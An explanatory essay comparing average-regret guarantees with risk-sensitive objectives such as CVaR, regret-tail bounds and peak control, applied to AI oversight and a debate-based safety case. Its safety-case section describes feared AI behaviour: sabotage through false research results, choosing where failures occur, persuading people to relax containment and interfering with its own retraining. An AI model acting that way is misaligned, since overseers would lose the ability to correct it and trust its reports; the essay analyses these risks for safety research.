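# Risk-sensitive and catastrophe-weighted alternatives to average regret

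## What an average-regret guarantee promises an overseer

Average regret is how much worse a learning system does than a good benchmark, averaged over many decisions. Computer scientists and economists use it to judge programs that must act before the consequences are known, such as those that set prices, route network traffic or choose advertisements. AI safety researchers also use it as a guarantee for oversight, the work of checking and correcting an AI system whose actions people cannot all verify. But an average doesn't show how harm is distributed, so a system with low average regret can still have a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Several fields have therefore developed objectives that give the worst outcomes more weight. Some average only over the worst cases. Others set a fixed limit on harm, rank catastrophe above every other loss, or limit the chance that a catastrophe ever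 happens.

### Regret in a sequence of decisions

Online learning is the study of learners that decide again and again and learn as they go. In each round the learner makes a choice, pays a loss, receives some feedback and chooses again. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook, opens with a guessing game. An adversary picks a secret number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, the adversary reveals it, and the learner pays the square of the difference. A large total loss after T rounds may mean a bad learner or merely a hard sequence of numbers. Orabona therefore subtracts the loss that a benchmark, the best single guess in hindsight, would have paid on the same sequence. What remains is the regret. If ℓₜ is the loss function in round t, xₜ the learner's choice and u the benchmark's choice, then

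Regret = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u), with both sums running from t = 1 to T.

Regret divided by T is the average regret, and a learner is "no-regret" when this average goes to zero as T grows. The idea of regret goes back to 1951 and the statistician Leonard Savage, who disliked the word because it seemed "charged with emotion".

A no-regret learner can keep making mistakes forever, as long as its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If total regret is √T, the average is 1/√T. Between round 100 and round 10,000, the total rises from 10 to 100 while the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. According to *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025), √T is the rate for gradient descent, the method of small corrections behind most machine learning, when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms). Strongly convex losses, which curve upward everywhere, allow a rate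 of log T, and the guessing game has losses of this kind. A learner that always guesses the mean of the past numbers has a total regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, because after t rounds one more number can shift the mean only by an amount of order 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, that limits total regret to about 41, or 0.004 per round.

Choosing among separate actions is harder. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, considers a learner with N actions whose payoffs lie between 0 and h, and who sees after each round what every action would have paid. No deterministic rule works here. An adversary who can predict the choice pays 0 for it and 1 for everything else, which keeps the average regret at one half or more. The remedy is to randomise. A rule named exponential weights gives each action a probability that rises with its past payoffs, at a learning rate η. A high η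 makes the learner jumpy and costs up to ηhT over the run; a low η makes it slow and costs up to (h/η) ln N. Balancing the two costs gives an expected average regret of at most

2h√(ln N / T).

With ten actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.03 per round.

The bound is a worst-case guarantee in the sense that it holds for every sequence of payoffs, including one that an adversary designs. But it is proportional to h, the range of possible losses in one round, so an overseer who wants it to cover a disaster has to make h large enough to include the disaster. Hartline's learner also receives unusually good feedback. An overseer is often closer to the spam filter in Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's book, which receives corrections only on the e-mails it lets through to the inbox.

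### The low-stakes setting

In oversight, the benchmark is an aligned model, one that does what its overseers intend. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the conditions under which a √T guarantee against that benchmark would be enough. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) adopt his definition of a low-stakes setting for their work at the UK AI Security Institute. They restate it as a setting where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage.

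In the formal version, Uₜ(y) is the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and then behaves as an aligned model would at every later step. The largest possible difference in Uₜ between any two outputs is ρ. The retraining delay is k, which means developers can train the system on everything up to step t in time for its decision at step t + k. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's, where O means "up to a constant factor".

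The definition of U assumes good behaviour after the current step in order to split one long run into separate steps. Here yₜ is the actual output at step t, and aₜ is the output an aligned model would give. A system that gives yₜ now and behaves well afterwards will give aₜ₊₁ at the next step, so Uₜ(yₜ) equals Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁) in expectation. When the differences Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) are added over all steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving exactly the shortfall of the real system against an aligned one. This shortfall is a regret, with ρ in place of Hartline's h. For convex losses and a delay of one step, gradient descent keeps it to order ρ√T, and the goal allows a further factor of k for slower retraining.

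Neural networks do not have convex losses, and UK AISI's alignment team acknowledges in its 2025 research agenda that we can use learning theory to determine when training comes near the optimum only if everything is convex. For the systems an overseer worries about, the √T rate is therefore a reasonable expectation rather than a theorem.

Even as a theorem, the guarantee would be empty unless ρk were small. The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, since it can make k decisions, each losing at most ρ. Suppose an aligned model would produce 1 unit of value per decision over a run of 10,000 decisions. Ignoring the constant factor, if ρ is 1 and developers retrain after every decision, the permitted gap is 100 units, which most overseers could accept. If they retrain only after every hundred decisions, the permitted gap is 10,000 units, so a system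 that produced nothing of value would satisfy the bound. If they retrain after every decision but one decision can lose 10,000 units, the permitted gap is a million units. A longer run shrinks the gap relative to the total, since √T grows more slowly than T, but this doesn't help if the damage ends the run.

The definition is also risk-neutral within a step. Because U is an expected utility, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000 units counts as much as a certain loss of 0.01. An overseer who thinks one large disaster is worse than many small harms of the same total size can write that view into the utility function, but the definition does not include it.

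### A safety case that relies on low stakes

Buhl and colleagues use the low-stakes setting in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They criticise AI researchers for arguing mostly about the moment of deployment, whereas safety engineers build the argument over a system's whole life. Part of that criticism doesn't apply to Buhl and colleagues, who base their argument on how developers train the system and have developers keep training it during use.

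Their example is an AI agent that does machine-learning research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, say 12 hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human labour. It sends out something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main fear is sabotage, for instance by false results. To make the agent honest, the developers train it by debate: two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a model that simulates a human judge picks the winner, and the winner receives the reward. In deployment the debates continue over every action, with retraining every k steps. The argument for safety has four key claims:

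1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best play that the game allows.
2. When the debaters play that well, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claims 1 and 2 concern the game and what it rewards, and don't depend on the size of a possible harm. Claim 3 does depend on low stakes, because retraining corrects a fault only after the system has shown it, so the developers must be able to tolerate the errors that come first. Claim 4 is the low-stakes assumption itself. Buhl and colleagues write that claims 3 and 4 fail in high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be in such settings.

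To defend claim 4, they assume that each error has the worst effect it could have, and then ask how many bad actions, Z, successful sabotage would need. The risk depends heavily on Z. For example, if an agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and makes independent errors at a rate of one in a thousand, the chance of sabotage is about one in ten million when it needs ten bad actions, but 63% when it needs only one. Independence is an optimistic assumption because, as UK AISI warns, a sufficiently advanced model might choose where its failures occur.

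In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues suggest a regret bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T) for a version in terms of utility. The second term grows in proportion to T, so the average regret settles at a floor of order ρε′ instead of going to zero. Debate training of this kind would give a learner whose average shortfall is small if both the error rate and the loss from an error are small, which is weaker than no-regret in the strict sense.

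The low-stakes assumption is open to doubt for an AI researcher in a sealed datacentre. In the discussion under the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one of its authors agreed with a sceptical reader that claim 4 is the weakest part of the argument. The author worried that the set-up might not hold, because the agent might persuade people to relax it or interfere with its own retraining. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who include three of the sketch's four authors, have since raised a deeper difficulty in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They point out that most sciences correct their mistakes by trying things and seeing what fails, but research on aligning AI lacks a safe way to do this. If AI agents help to produce an overconfident safety assessment, the mistake may come to light only after a company has deployed a misaligned successor.

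In Christiano's terms, this undermines both parts of ρk. The relevant delay is the time until an error shows up in the data, which can be far longer than the time between training updates, and the harm from an error includes whatever people do because they believe the false paper. Resetting the datacentre every 12 hours reduces neither the delay nor the harm. A sealed environment makes the agent's actions inside it low-stakes, but it does much less to limit the harm from the agent's conclusions, which are useful only if they leave the datacentre.

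Better debate protocols will not close this gap by themselves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that is simpler than the one Buhl and colleagues had in mind and has guarantees under a stronger notion of equilibrium. These guarantees, which the paper describes as worst-case, concern how the debaters play, so they strengthen the case for claim 2 but do not reduce the harm from the remaining errors. For high stakes, Buhl and colleagues tentatively suggest running the debates on candidate actions before the agent carries them out. They think this might be enough to repair claim 3 but would only partly repair claim 4.

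### Two policies with different kinds of harm

An example shows the difference between average regret and the risk of disaster. A developer can choose between two policies for a run of 10,000 decisions. The benchmark does no harm, so each policy's regret equals the harm it does.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm when something goes wrong | 1 unit | 10,000 units |
| Chance per decision | 0.02 | 0.000001 |
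| Expected harm per decision | 0.02 units | 0.01 units |
| Expected harm per run | 200 units | 100 units |
| Chance of a 10,000-unit disaster per run | none | about 1% |

B has half the average regret of A. An overseer who watches both will usually also find B better, because A does visible harm about once in fifty decisions, while 99 in 100 runs of B cause no harm. An overseer who judges by the worst cases, for example by conditional value at risk (the average loss over the worst share q of cases), may well prefer A.

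Hartline's formula does reflect the danger in B to a limited extent. With two actions and a range of 10,000 units, it guarantees an average regret of at most about 167 units per decision over the run, but the two policies differ by only 0.01. The bound would fall to 0.01 after about 2.8 trillion decisions.

Whether B counts as low-stakes depends on where its randomness comes from. Suppose the system always gives an ordinary output, but one in a million leads to disaster because of chance events in the world. Each output then has an expected harm of 0.01 units, and B has lower stakes than A by the formal definition. Now suppose the system itself gives a destructive output once in a million decisions. That output does 10,000 units of harm with certainty, so ρ must be at least 10,000. The record of harm would look the same in both cases, but ρ differs by a factor of a million. B isn't low-stakes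 in the ordinary sense in either case, because a single decision can do enormous damage, but the formal definition counts it as low-stakes when the disaster depends on chance events after the output.

Policy B is a simple case because its disasters have a known size and do not interact. Harm is heavy-tailed when the chance that it exceeds x falls only as a power of x. Rare events then account for much of the total, as when a few enormous wildfires burn most of the land lost in a decade. No modest value of ρ or h can cover such harm. Harm is superadditive when several actions together cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone, as when a sleeping pill and a few drinks, each tolerable separately, stop a person's breathing. Hartline's model rules out superadditive harm by assuming that an action affects only the payoff of its own round. An AI research agent is not restricted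 this way, and Buhl and colleagues concede that debate might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together.

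## How bad a single run can be when average regret is low

Policy B never changed, and its risk came from the possible outcomes of its actions, which were disastrous in about 1 run in 100. A learner adds a second source of risk because its later choices depend on earlier observations, so on the same problem it can settle on good choices in one run and bad ones in another. Conditional value at risk and similar measures usually apply to the outcomes of actions, whereas the regret distribution describes how widely a learner's total regret varies across runs. Some of those runs can be very bad even when average regret is low.

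### Choosing among options with unknown payoffs

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of several options, called arms, each of which gives random rewards from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know. It sees only the reward from the arm it picked, whereas Hartline's learner saw the reward that every action would have given. It must divide its rounds between testing arms it knows little about and using the arm that looks best. Doctors who allocate patients between two treatments during a trial have the same problem.

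An arm's gap is the difference between its mean reward and the best arm's. Regret in a bandit is the sum, over all arms, of the arm's gap times the number of times the learner plays it. This definition leaves out luck in the rewards, but the omission matters little when the noise is mild. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, show that luck alone adds x units of loss with a chance of at most exp(−x²/(2σ²T)), where σ measures the noise in one reward and T is the number of rounds. With σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the chance of losing 1,000 units this way is below 1 in 10²¹, so a loss of that size almost certainly comes from the learner's choices.

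Many bandit learners use an upper-confidence rule, which scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The learner then plays the arm with the highest score. After n plays of an arm, the usual bonus is σ√(η ln T / n), where η is a tuning constant. An arm with few plays has a large bonus, so the learner tries it again even if its average is poor.

*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) starts from a limit that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. Over T rounds, a learner that does reasonably well on every problem in a class must play each inferior arm about ln T / d times or more, where d is the average information one reward from that arm gives for telling it apart from an arm as good as the best. For normally distributed rewards, d is the squared gap divided by 2σ². With two arms, a gap of 0.5, σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about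 74 plays of the worse arm, which gives a regret of 37, or 0.004 per round. Fan and Glynn call a learner optimised if it reaches this limit as T grows. Well-known examples are KL-UCB, a refined upper-confidence rule, and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best.

### Why the best averages come with heavy tails

For normally distributed rewards and many other continuous ones, Fan and Glynn prove that every optimised learner has

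P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x from any small power of T up to a constant fraction of T. The approximation holds on a logarithmic scale, so it fixes the power of x but not the constant in front. A loss ten times as large is only about ten times less likely, even when the loss is proportional to the length of the run.

Optimising average regret makes the tail of the regret distribution about as heavy as a low average allows. Markov's inequality limits the chance of a regret above x to the expected regret divided by x, which here is of order ln T / x. If the chance of a regret above x were exactly 1/x, regrets between 100 and 1,000 would add as much to expected regret as those between 1,000 and 10,000. The logarithmic guarantee does not extend to higher powers of regret, which matter if, for instance, harm grows as a power of the number of mistakes. The expected square of regret grows roughly in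 proportion to T or faster.

The bad runs come about in four steps:

1. By chance, the best arm pays badly in its first few trials, and its average falls below the second-best arm's.
2. The learner switches to the second-best arm, which pays what the learner expects.
3. The learner rarely goes back, because an optimised learner gives an arm that looks inferior only about ln T trials in the whole run.
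4. If those few trials also go badly, the mistake persists, and nearly every round costs the gap.

The 1/x law follows from counting these trials. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the true means of the best and second-best arms, and suppose the best arm looks as if its mean were z, which is below μ₂. Write d(z, μ) for the information per reward that separates an arm with mean z from one with mean μ. The learner will try the best arm about ln T / d(z, μ₂) times. The chance that n rewards from the best arm look like rewards from an arm with mean z is about exp(−n·d(z, μ₁)). Putting the first expression in place of n gives a probability of about

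T^(−d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂)).

For normally distributed rewards, the ratio in the exponent is ((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))². With a gap of 0.5 between the two means, the ratio is 2.25 if the best arm looks one unit worse than its rival, 1.36 if it looks three units worse, and close to 1 if it looks far worse than that. A run is therefore most likely to be ruined when the best arm gives very low rewards in its first few trials, which happens with probability about 1/T.

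The opposite mistake, overrating a bad arm, is far rarer because the learner keeps playing that arm and would need a number of lucky rewards proportional to T. Fan and Glynn also prove that in runs with large regret, the learner's estimates of the inferior arms are almost certainly accurate. This makes a bad run hard for an overseer to diagnose, because the arm in use performs just as the learner predicted. The error is in an old estimate of a better arm, based on a handful of trials.

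The exact 1/x law depends on the form of the rewards. When each reward is either success or failure, the tail is lighter because a long string of failures is clearly less likely from a good arm than from a mediocre one. If the best arm succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of a regret above x falls as x^(−1.41) when the second-best succeeds 68% of the time, and as x^(−1.13) when it succeeds 76% of the time. The exponent approaches −1 as the two success rates get closer.

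The law also assumes that the learner has the right model of the noise, and small errors in that model increase even the average regret. If KL-UCB assumes half the true variance, the tail falls only as x^(−1/2), and expected regret grows at nearly √T or faster instead of ln T. If successive rewards have a correlation of 0.5, expected regret grows at nearly T^(2/3) or faster, even if the learner has the variance right.

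### The price of a thinner tail

Fan and Glynn address this by modifying KL-UCB to explore (1+b) times as much, which makes the tail fall at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)) and multiplies expected regret by 1+b. They also prove that no learner can get this tail with lower expected regret across a whole class of problems. In the two-arm example, b = 1 would raise expected regret from about 37 to 74 units over 10,000 rounds, while the chance of a regret proportional to T would fall from order 1/T to order 1/T². Average regret would also stay logarithmic when the true variance is up to twice what the algorithm is designed for, so for most overseers the added exploration would be worth the higher expected regret.

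Simchi-Levi and colleagues call a learner light-tailed if its chance of a regret proportional to T falls exponentially in some power of T. A learner is consistent if, on every fixed problem, its expected regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T. They prove that no consistent learner can be light-tailed, including any learner with logarithmic expected regret.

A learner that gives up consistency can still have a good worst-case average. The best possible worst-case rate is about √T, where the worst case means the hardest problem for each T, typically one with a very small gap. Simchi-Levi and colleagues reach this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, with a chance of linear regret of about exp(−√T), and they prove that no learner with the √T rate can do better. They only need to change the bonus, from σ√(η ln T / n) to

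σ√(η T ln T) / n.

The new bonus is √(T/n) times the old one. In a run of 10,000 rounds, it is 100 times as large after one play of an arm and 10 times as large after 100 plays. With two arms, the learner keeps testing both for roughly the first √T rounds regardless of the rewards, so a few bad rewards at the start can't rule out the best arm. The bonus then shrinks quickly and the learner settles on one arm. If the value of σ is wrong, the √T rate and the exponential tail still hold, with worse constants.

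*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) gives the full trade-off between expected regret and the chance of a large regret. Suppose a learner is allowed an expected regret of about T^α in the worst case and about T^β on any fixed problem, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1 and β ≤ α. If the learner knows T in advance, the smallest achievable probability of a regret above x is about exp(−T^β) on a fixed problem and about exp(−min(x/T^(1−α), T^β)) in the worst case. The table combines these rates with Fan and Glynn's and omits constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

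| Expected regret on a fixed problem | Chance of a regret proportional to T |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic, at the Lai–Robbins limit | about 1/T |
| 1+b times that limit | about 1/T^(1+b) |
| T^β, with β above 0 | about exp(−T^β) |
| √T | about exp(−√T) |

If the learner doesn't know the deployment length T in advance, T^β becomes x^β on a fixed problem, which makes moderately large losses more likely. An overseer who fixes the length beforehand can therefore make such losses less likely at the same average regret.

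These results assume a finite number of arms and noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) relaxes the condition on rewards for optimised learners. Fan and Glynn had proved matching upper and lower limits on the tail only for families of distributions with a single unknown parameter. Panda and Agrawal study an upper-confidence rule that also handles any rewards between fixed bounds, as well as heavy-tailed rewards if the learner knows a limit on one of their higher moments. The chance that this rule plays the second-best arm more than x times falls at least as fast as 1/x. For the third-best arm, the chance falls at least as fast as 1/x², because both better arms must look bad.

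So the regret tail need not be heavier than 1/x, even when rewards are heavy-tailed. For the two broad classes, 1/x is an upper bound, and the true tail may be lighter. Panda and Agrawal find the exact exponent only in narrower cases, such as rewards drawn from a known finite list of values, where it matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound.

Another approach, from *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024), counts a loss only when the chosen arm's mean reward falls below a "good enough" threshold. If at least one arm meets the threshold, the algorithm SELECT-LITE has constant expected regret by this measure and a light tail, and neither gets worse as T grows. If no arm meets it, the only guarantee is that ordinary expected regret grows more slowly than T. This suits an overseer who wants an acceptable option rather than the best one and can name a threshold that some option reaches.

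### How far the bandit results carry

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, actions can change the state of the world and so affect later options. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) bounds the probability of large regret for learners that repeat a task over many episodes and add a bonus to actions they have rarely tried. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how fast the bonus grows with the number of episodes. A higher value raises the bound on expected regret but extends the range over which large regrets become rare as quickly as under a normal distribution.

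The trade-off therefore still holds, but only for problems that are small enough to list every state and action in a table and that have a minimum gap between the best action and the rest. The constants are also large. With 10 states, 2 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a minimum gap of 0.1, Khodadadian and Moharrami's main bound is uninformative for about the first 9 million episodes, because it allows more regret than the learner could incur.

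None of these theorems applies to neural networks. A network shares its weights across situations, so it has no separate estimate for each option and no simple count of trials from which to compute a bonus. Many deployed models also don't learn during a run. Their chance of error is fixed when deployment begins, and the variation that matters is between training runs.

The mechanism probably carries over to neural networks better than the exponents do. Any system that influences its own training data can drop a good option after a few bad results and then collect little evidence for returning to it. This can happen in reinforcement learning, and also in the retraining during deployment that Buhl and colleagues rely on, because the developers train on what the system did. But this is an argument by analogy, and the bandit papers include no tests of it on neural networks.

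### The worst moment of a run

Even a ruined bandit run is a long series of small losses, because no round costs more than the largest gap. Where one extreme moment can do the damage, as when a power grid overloads or an aircraft leaves its safe range, the total over the run may be the wrong quantity to limit. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, solves a small control problem of this kind exactly. A single number x describes the system, and it should stay near zero. At each step

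xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

where uₜ is the controller's input and wₜ is a disturbance between −1 and 1 that an adversary chooses. The constant a lies somewhere between −Δ and Δ, and the controller doesn't know where. The aim is to keep the peak, the largest size that x ever reaches, as low as possible in the worst case. Ho proves that the best achievable peak is exactly 1 + Δ.

No controller can do better, because the adversary can attack in two steps. The system starts at zero, where a has no effect, so a first disturbance can push x to 1 or −1 without revealing anything about a. One of the two extreme values of a then pushes x in the same direction as the controller's input, and if the input is zero, either extreme works. A second disturbance pushes x by 1 more in that direction, so |x| reaches at least 1 + Δ.

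To achieve this value, Ho's controller tracks the interval of a values that fit the data and acts as if a were the midpoint. Each observation confines a to a window of width 2/|xₜ|, so a large x gives a precise estimate of a. Ho shows that the length of the interval times the size of x never exceeds 2Δ. The midpoint is off by at most half the interval's length, so this error contributes at most Δ to the next x, and the disturbance contributes at most 1. With Δ = 5, x goes from 0 to 1 to 6 in the worst run. The jump to 6 reveals a exactly, and x then stays between −1 and 1.

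Ho then compares peak with regret, using the size of x as the cost of each step and a controller that knows a as the benchmark. Regret can be low even when the peak is unlimited. To show this, Ho adds deliberate jolts to the midpoint controller at times that keep doubling, each with a size proportional to the square root of the time. Total regret grows only as √T, which counts as good in the low-stakes setting, but the peak grows without limit because the jolts do.

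A controller with the best possible guarantee on peak state can still have high regret. Suppose Δ is 5, a is 1, and the adversary disturbs the system only once, by 1/6. The state is then so small that every value of a between −5 and 5 still fits the data. The midpoint of that range is zero, so the midpoint controller does nothing and x stays at 1/6 forever. Over 10,000 steps its regret is about 1,667 and still growing in proportion to T, although x never comes near the guaranteed limit of 6.

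A guarantee on regret therefore doesn't imply one on the peak, or vice versa. Ho's examples don't show that the two goals conflict, because the linear regret is specific to the midpoint controller. Other controllers also achieve the optimal peak, and one of them might have low regret too.

Ho's problem differs more sharply from the bandit results on exploration. In a bandit, more trials make the tail thinner, and each trial adds at most one gap to the regret. In Ho's problem, testing the system at the start with an input of 0.5 raises the worst-case peak from 6 to at least 8.5, because the unknown a can multiply the test input before the controller learns anything from it. Extra exploration protects against bad runs only where a single trial can do little harm, as the low-stakes assumption ensures.

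Ho's theorem assumes conditions that rarely hold for a trained network: the controller measures the state exactly, inputs can be any size without penalty, the limits on a and on the disturbance are known, and a never changes. If a can vary over time and Δ is 1 or more, no controller can guarantee a finite peak. The exact result also covers only one dimension. For n dimensions, Ho conjectures that the best achievable peak grows roughly as Δⁿ, which would be almost ten million for Δ = 5 and n = 10.

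## Conditional value at risk as the objective

Ho's controller limits the largest value the system ever reaches, however unlikely that value is. Average regret counts a disaster only in proportion to its probability. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the average loss over the worst share q of cases, so it equals the ordinary average when q is 100% and approaches the worst possible loss as q shrinks towards zero. Users of CVaR have to choose q. They also have to define a case as a single decision, a whole run, or the regret of a learner, and this definition can reverse the ranking of two policies.

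### From value at risk to conditional value at risk

Both measures are standard in finance, where an investor wants to know how much a portfolio might lose. For a random loss L, the value at risk (VaR) is the loss that L exceeds in only the worst share q of cases:

VaR(L) = the smallest v for which P(L > v) ≤ q.

VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure how severe the outcomes beyond that point are. Policy B has a one-in-a-million chance per decision of causing a 10,000-unit disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster in a run of 10,000 decisions is 0.995%. Because this is below 1%, the VaR of its total harm at q = 1% is zero, and it would still be zero if the disaster were a thousand times larger. Policy A does one unit of harm in 2% of decisions. Its total harm per run averages about 200 units with a standard deviation of 14, which gives a VaR of about 233, so an overseer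 who ranked the two policies by VaR would choose B.

CVaR averages over the tail instead of marking its edge. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, presented a way to calculate VaR and minimise CVaR at the same time. It rests on the formula

CVaR(L) = min over c of { c + (1/q) · E[(L − c)₊] },

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The number c is a trial threshold, and (L − c)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds it. The expectation E averages this excess over all cases, including the many with no excess. Dividing by q turns the result into an average per case in the tail, and adding c restores the part of the loss below the threshold.

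The minimisation sets the threshold c to the VaR. Raising c by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(L > c)/q times as much from the second. The sum therefore falls as long as the loss exceeds c in more than a share q of cases, which stops being true when c reaches the VaR. For the total harm of Policy B, the best threshold is zero. The expected harm per run is 100 units, so the formula gives 0 + 100/0.01 = 10,000. A threshold of 10,000 would give a slightly higher figure, about 10,050, because a run can contain two disasters.

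The formula also works when many cases have the same loss. In a single decision, Policy A does one unit of harm with probability 2%, so the worst 1% of cases includes only half of the harmful ones. The VaR is 1 and no loss exceeds it, so "the average of all losses above the VaR" is undefined, but the formula correctly gives 1. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to such distributions, which arise whenever a model consists of a finite number of scenarios. They also showed that linear programming can handle many large problems of this kind.

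### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have. If X and Y are losses and ρ is the measure, they are:

- **Monotonicity:** if X is never larger than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- **Translation:** a certain extra loss k adds exactly k, so ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) + k.
- **Homogeneity:** multiplying a loss by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.
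- **Subadditivity:** ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two losses never creates risk that was absent from both.

CVaR has all four properties. VaR lacks subadditivity, as Policy B shows. One run has a VaR of zero at q = 1%, but two independent runs together have a 1.99% chance of at least one disaster, so their VaR is 10,000. A company could run B a hundred times, report a VaR of zero for each run, and face a 63% chance of at least one disaster. CVaR is 10,000 for each run and 10,100 for two runs together, well below the sum of 20,000. However, subadditivity concerns losses that add up. Neither measure includes harm that two actions cause only in combination unless the model of the total loss does.

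Harry Markowitz introduced an older alternative, mean-variance, in 1952. Applied to harm, it scores an option by the variance of the harm plus a weight times its mean. The variance term penalises Policy B heavily. B's variance per decision is 100, against about 0.02 for A, so B wins only if the weight on the mean is close to 10,000 or higher. But mean-variance also penalises outcomes that are better than expected, so it violates monotonicity. With a weight of 1, an option that always causes 10 units of harm scores 10. An option that causes either 10 units or none, with equal chances, scores 30, although it never causes more harm than the first.

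A mean-variance objective also makes learning harder. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, measure risk by how much rewards vary over the course of one run. On a fixed problem, the lowest achievable regret still grows as log T, but in the worst case it grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Each round's contribution to regret depends on the rewards in all the other rounds, so regret is no longer a sum of separate losses. Even a player who knows every distribution may do best by switching arms. For instance, after an unusually high first reward, switching to an arm with a higher mean can keep the rewards closer together.

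### What the worst 1% is a share of

With q = 1%, CVaR ranks the two policies differently depending on the quantity it measures.

| Quantity | CVaR of Policy A | CVaR of Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one decision | 1 | 1 |
| Total harm over a run | about 237 | 10,000 |
| Harm per decision within one realised run | 1 in almost every run | 0 in 99 runs out of 100, otherwise usually 100 |
| Expected shortfall over a run against a harmless benchmark | 200 | 100 |

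For single decisions, the policies tie at q = 1%. A scores 1 because half of its harmful decisions fill its worst 1%, and B scores 1 because its expected harm of 0.01 units is divided by 0.01. The tie depends on the choice of q. With q = 0.1%, A still scores 1 but B scores 10. With q = 5%, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.2.

A is far better for the total over a run. Its harm comes from many small independent events, which largely even out over 10,000 decisions, and by the normal approximation its worst 1% of runs average 237. B's harm doesn't even out, because a single event accounts for the whole total. B has the lower CVaR of run totals only if q is above about 47%, which is too large a share of runs to count as the tail. An overseer who cares about whole deployments should therefore apply CVaR to run totals, because limiting the CVaR of each decision does not achieve the same thing.

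A single-decision criterion also ignores how harmful events are arranged in time. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to minimise the CVaR of the cost in one period, once the system has reached a steady state. They note that this criterion has the same value whether bad periods are isolated or clustered, provided they are equally common overall. The difference matters a great deal for a hospital that can treat ten emergencies a day but not a hundred, though it may not matter much for a factory that repairs a machine after each breakdown.

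The third row of the table describes what an overseer can observe in one run of 10,000 decisions, where the worst 1% is the 100 most harmful decisions. The result varies randomly from run to run, and B looks perfect by this measure until its first disaster. The fourth row uses regret as the bandit results define it, which leaves out luck. B's regret is then the same 100 units in every run, so its CVaR is also 100 and no longer reflects the chance of a disaster.

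### Plans that change halfway

The CVaR of a run total is a static criterion, because it looks at the whole run from the start. It can conflict with the same criterion applied later in the run. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant, and its overseer judges each day's loss by CVaR with q = 10%. A fault appears on one day in ten, and nothing goes wrong on the other days. When a fault appears, the system can shut the plant down and lose 5 units, or keep it running with a 10% chance of an accident that loses 20 units.

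At the start of the day, the worst 10% of cases are the days with a fault. On those days, shutting down loses 5 units and running on loses 2 on average, so the best plan is to keep running. When a fault appears, the overseer recalculates using only the cases with a fault. The worst 10% of these are accidents, so the CVaR of the loss is now 20 for running on and 5 for shutting down. The overseer reverses the plan, even though it already accounted for faults. This time-consistency problem arises because static CVaR averages over the whole tail and gives no extra weight to the worst losses within it, while the recalculation counts only the worst 10% of that tail.

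*Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) treats risk over several periods as a separate problem, partly because new information arrives along the way. It describes special cases that allow recursive calculation. Iterated CVaR is a recursive measure of this sort. The calculation starts with the CVaR of the last step in every possible situation, treats those values as losses at the step before, takes the CVaR again, and works back to the start. In the plant example, minimizing iterated CVaR leads to a shutdown being chosen both at the start of the day and when the fault appears, so the plan does not change.

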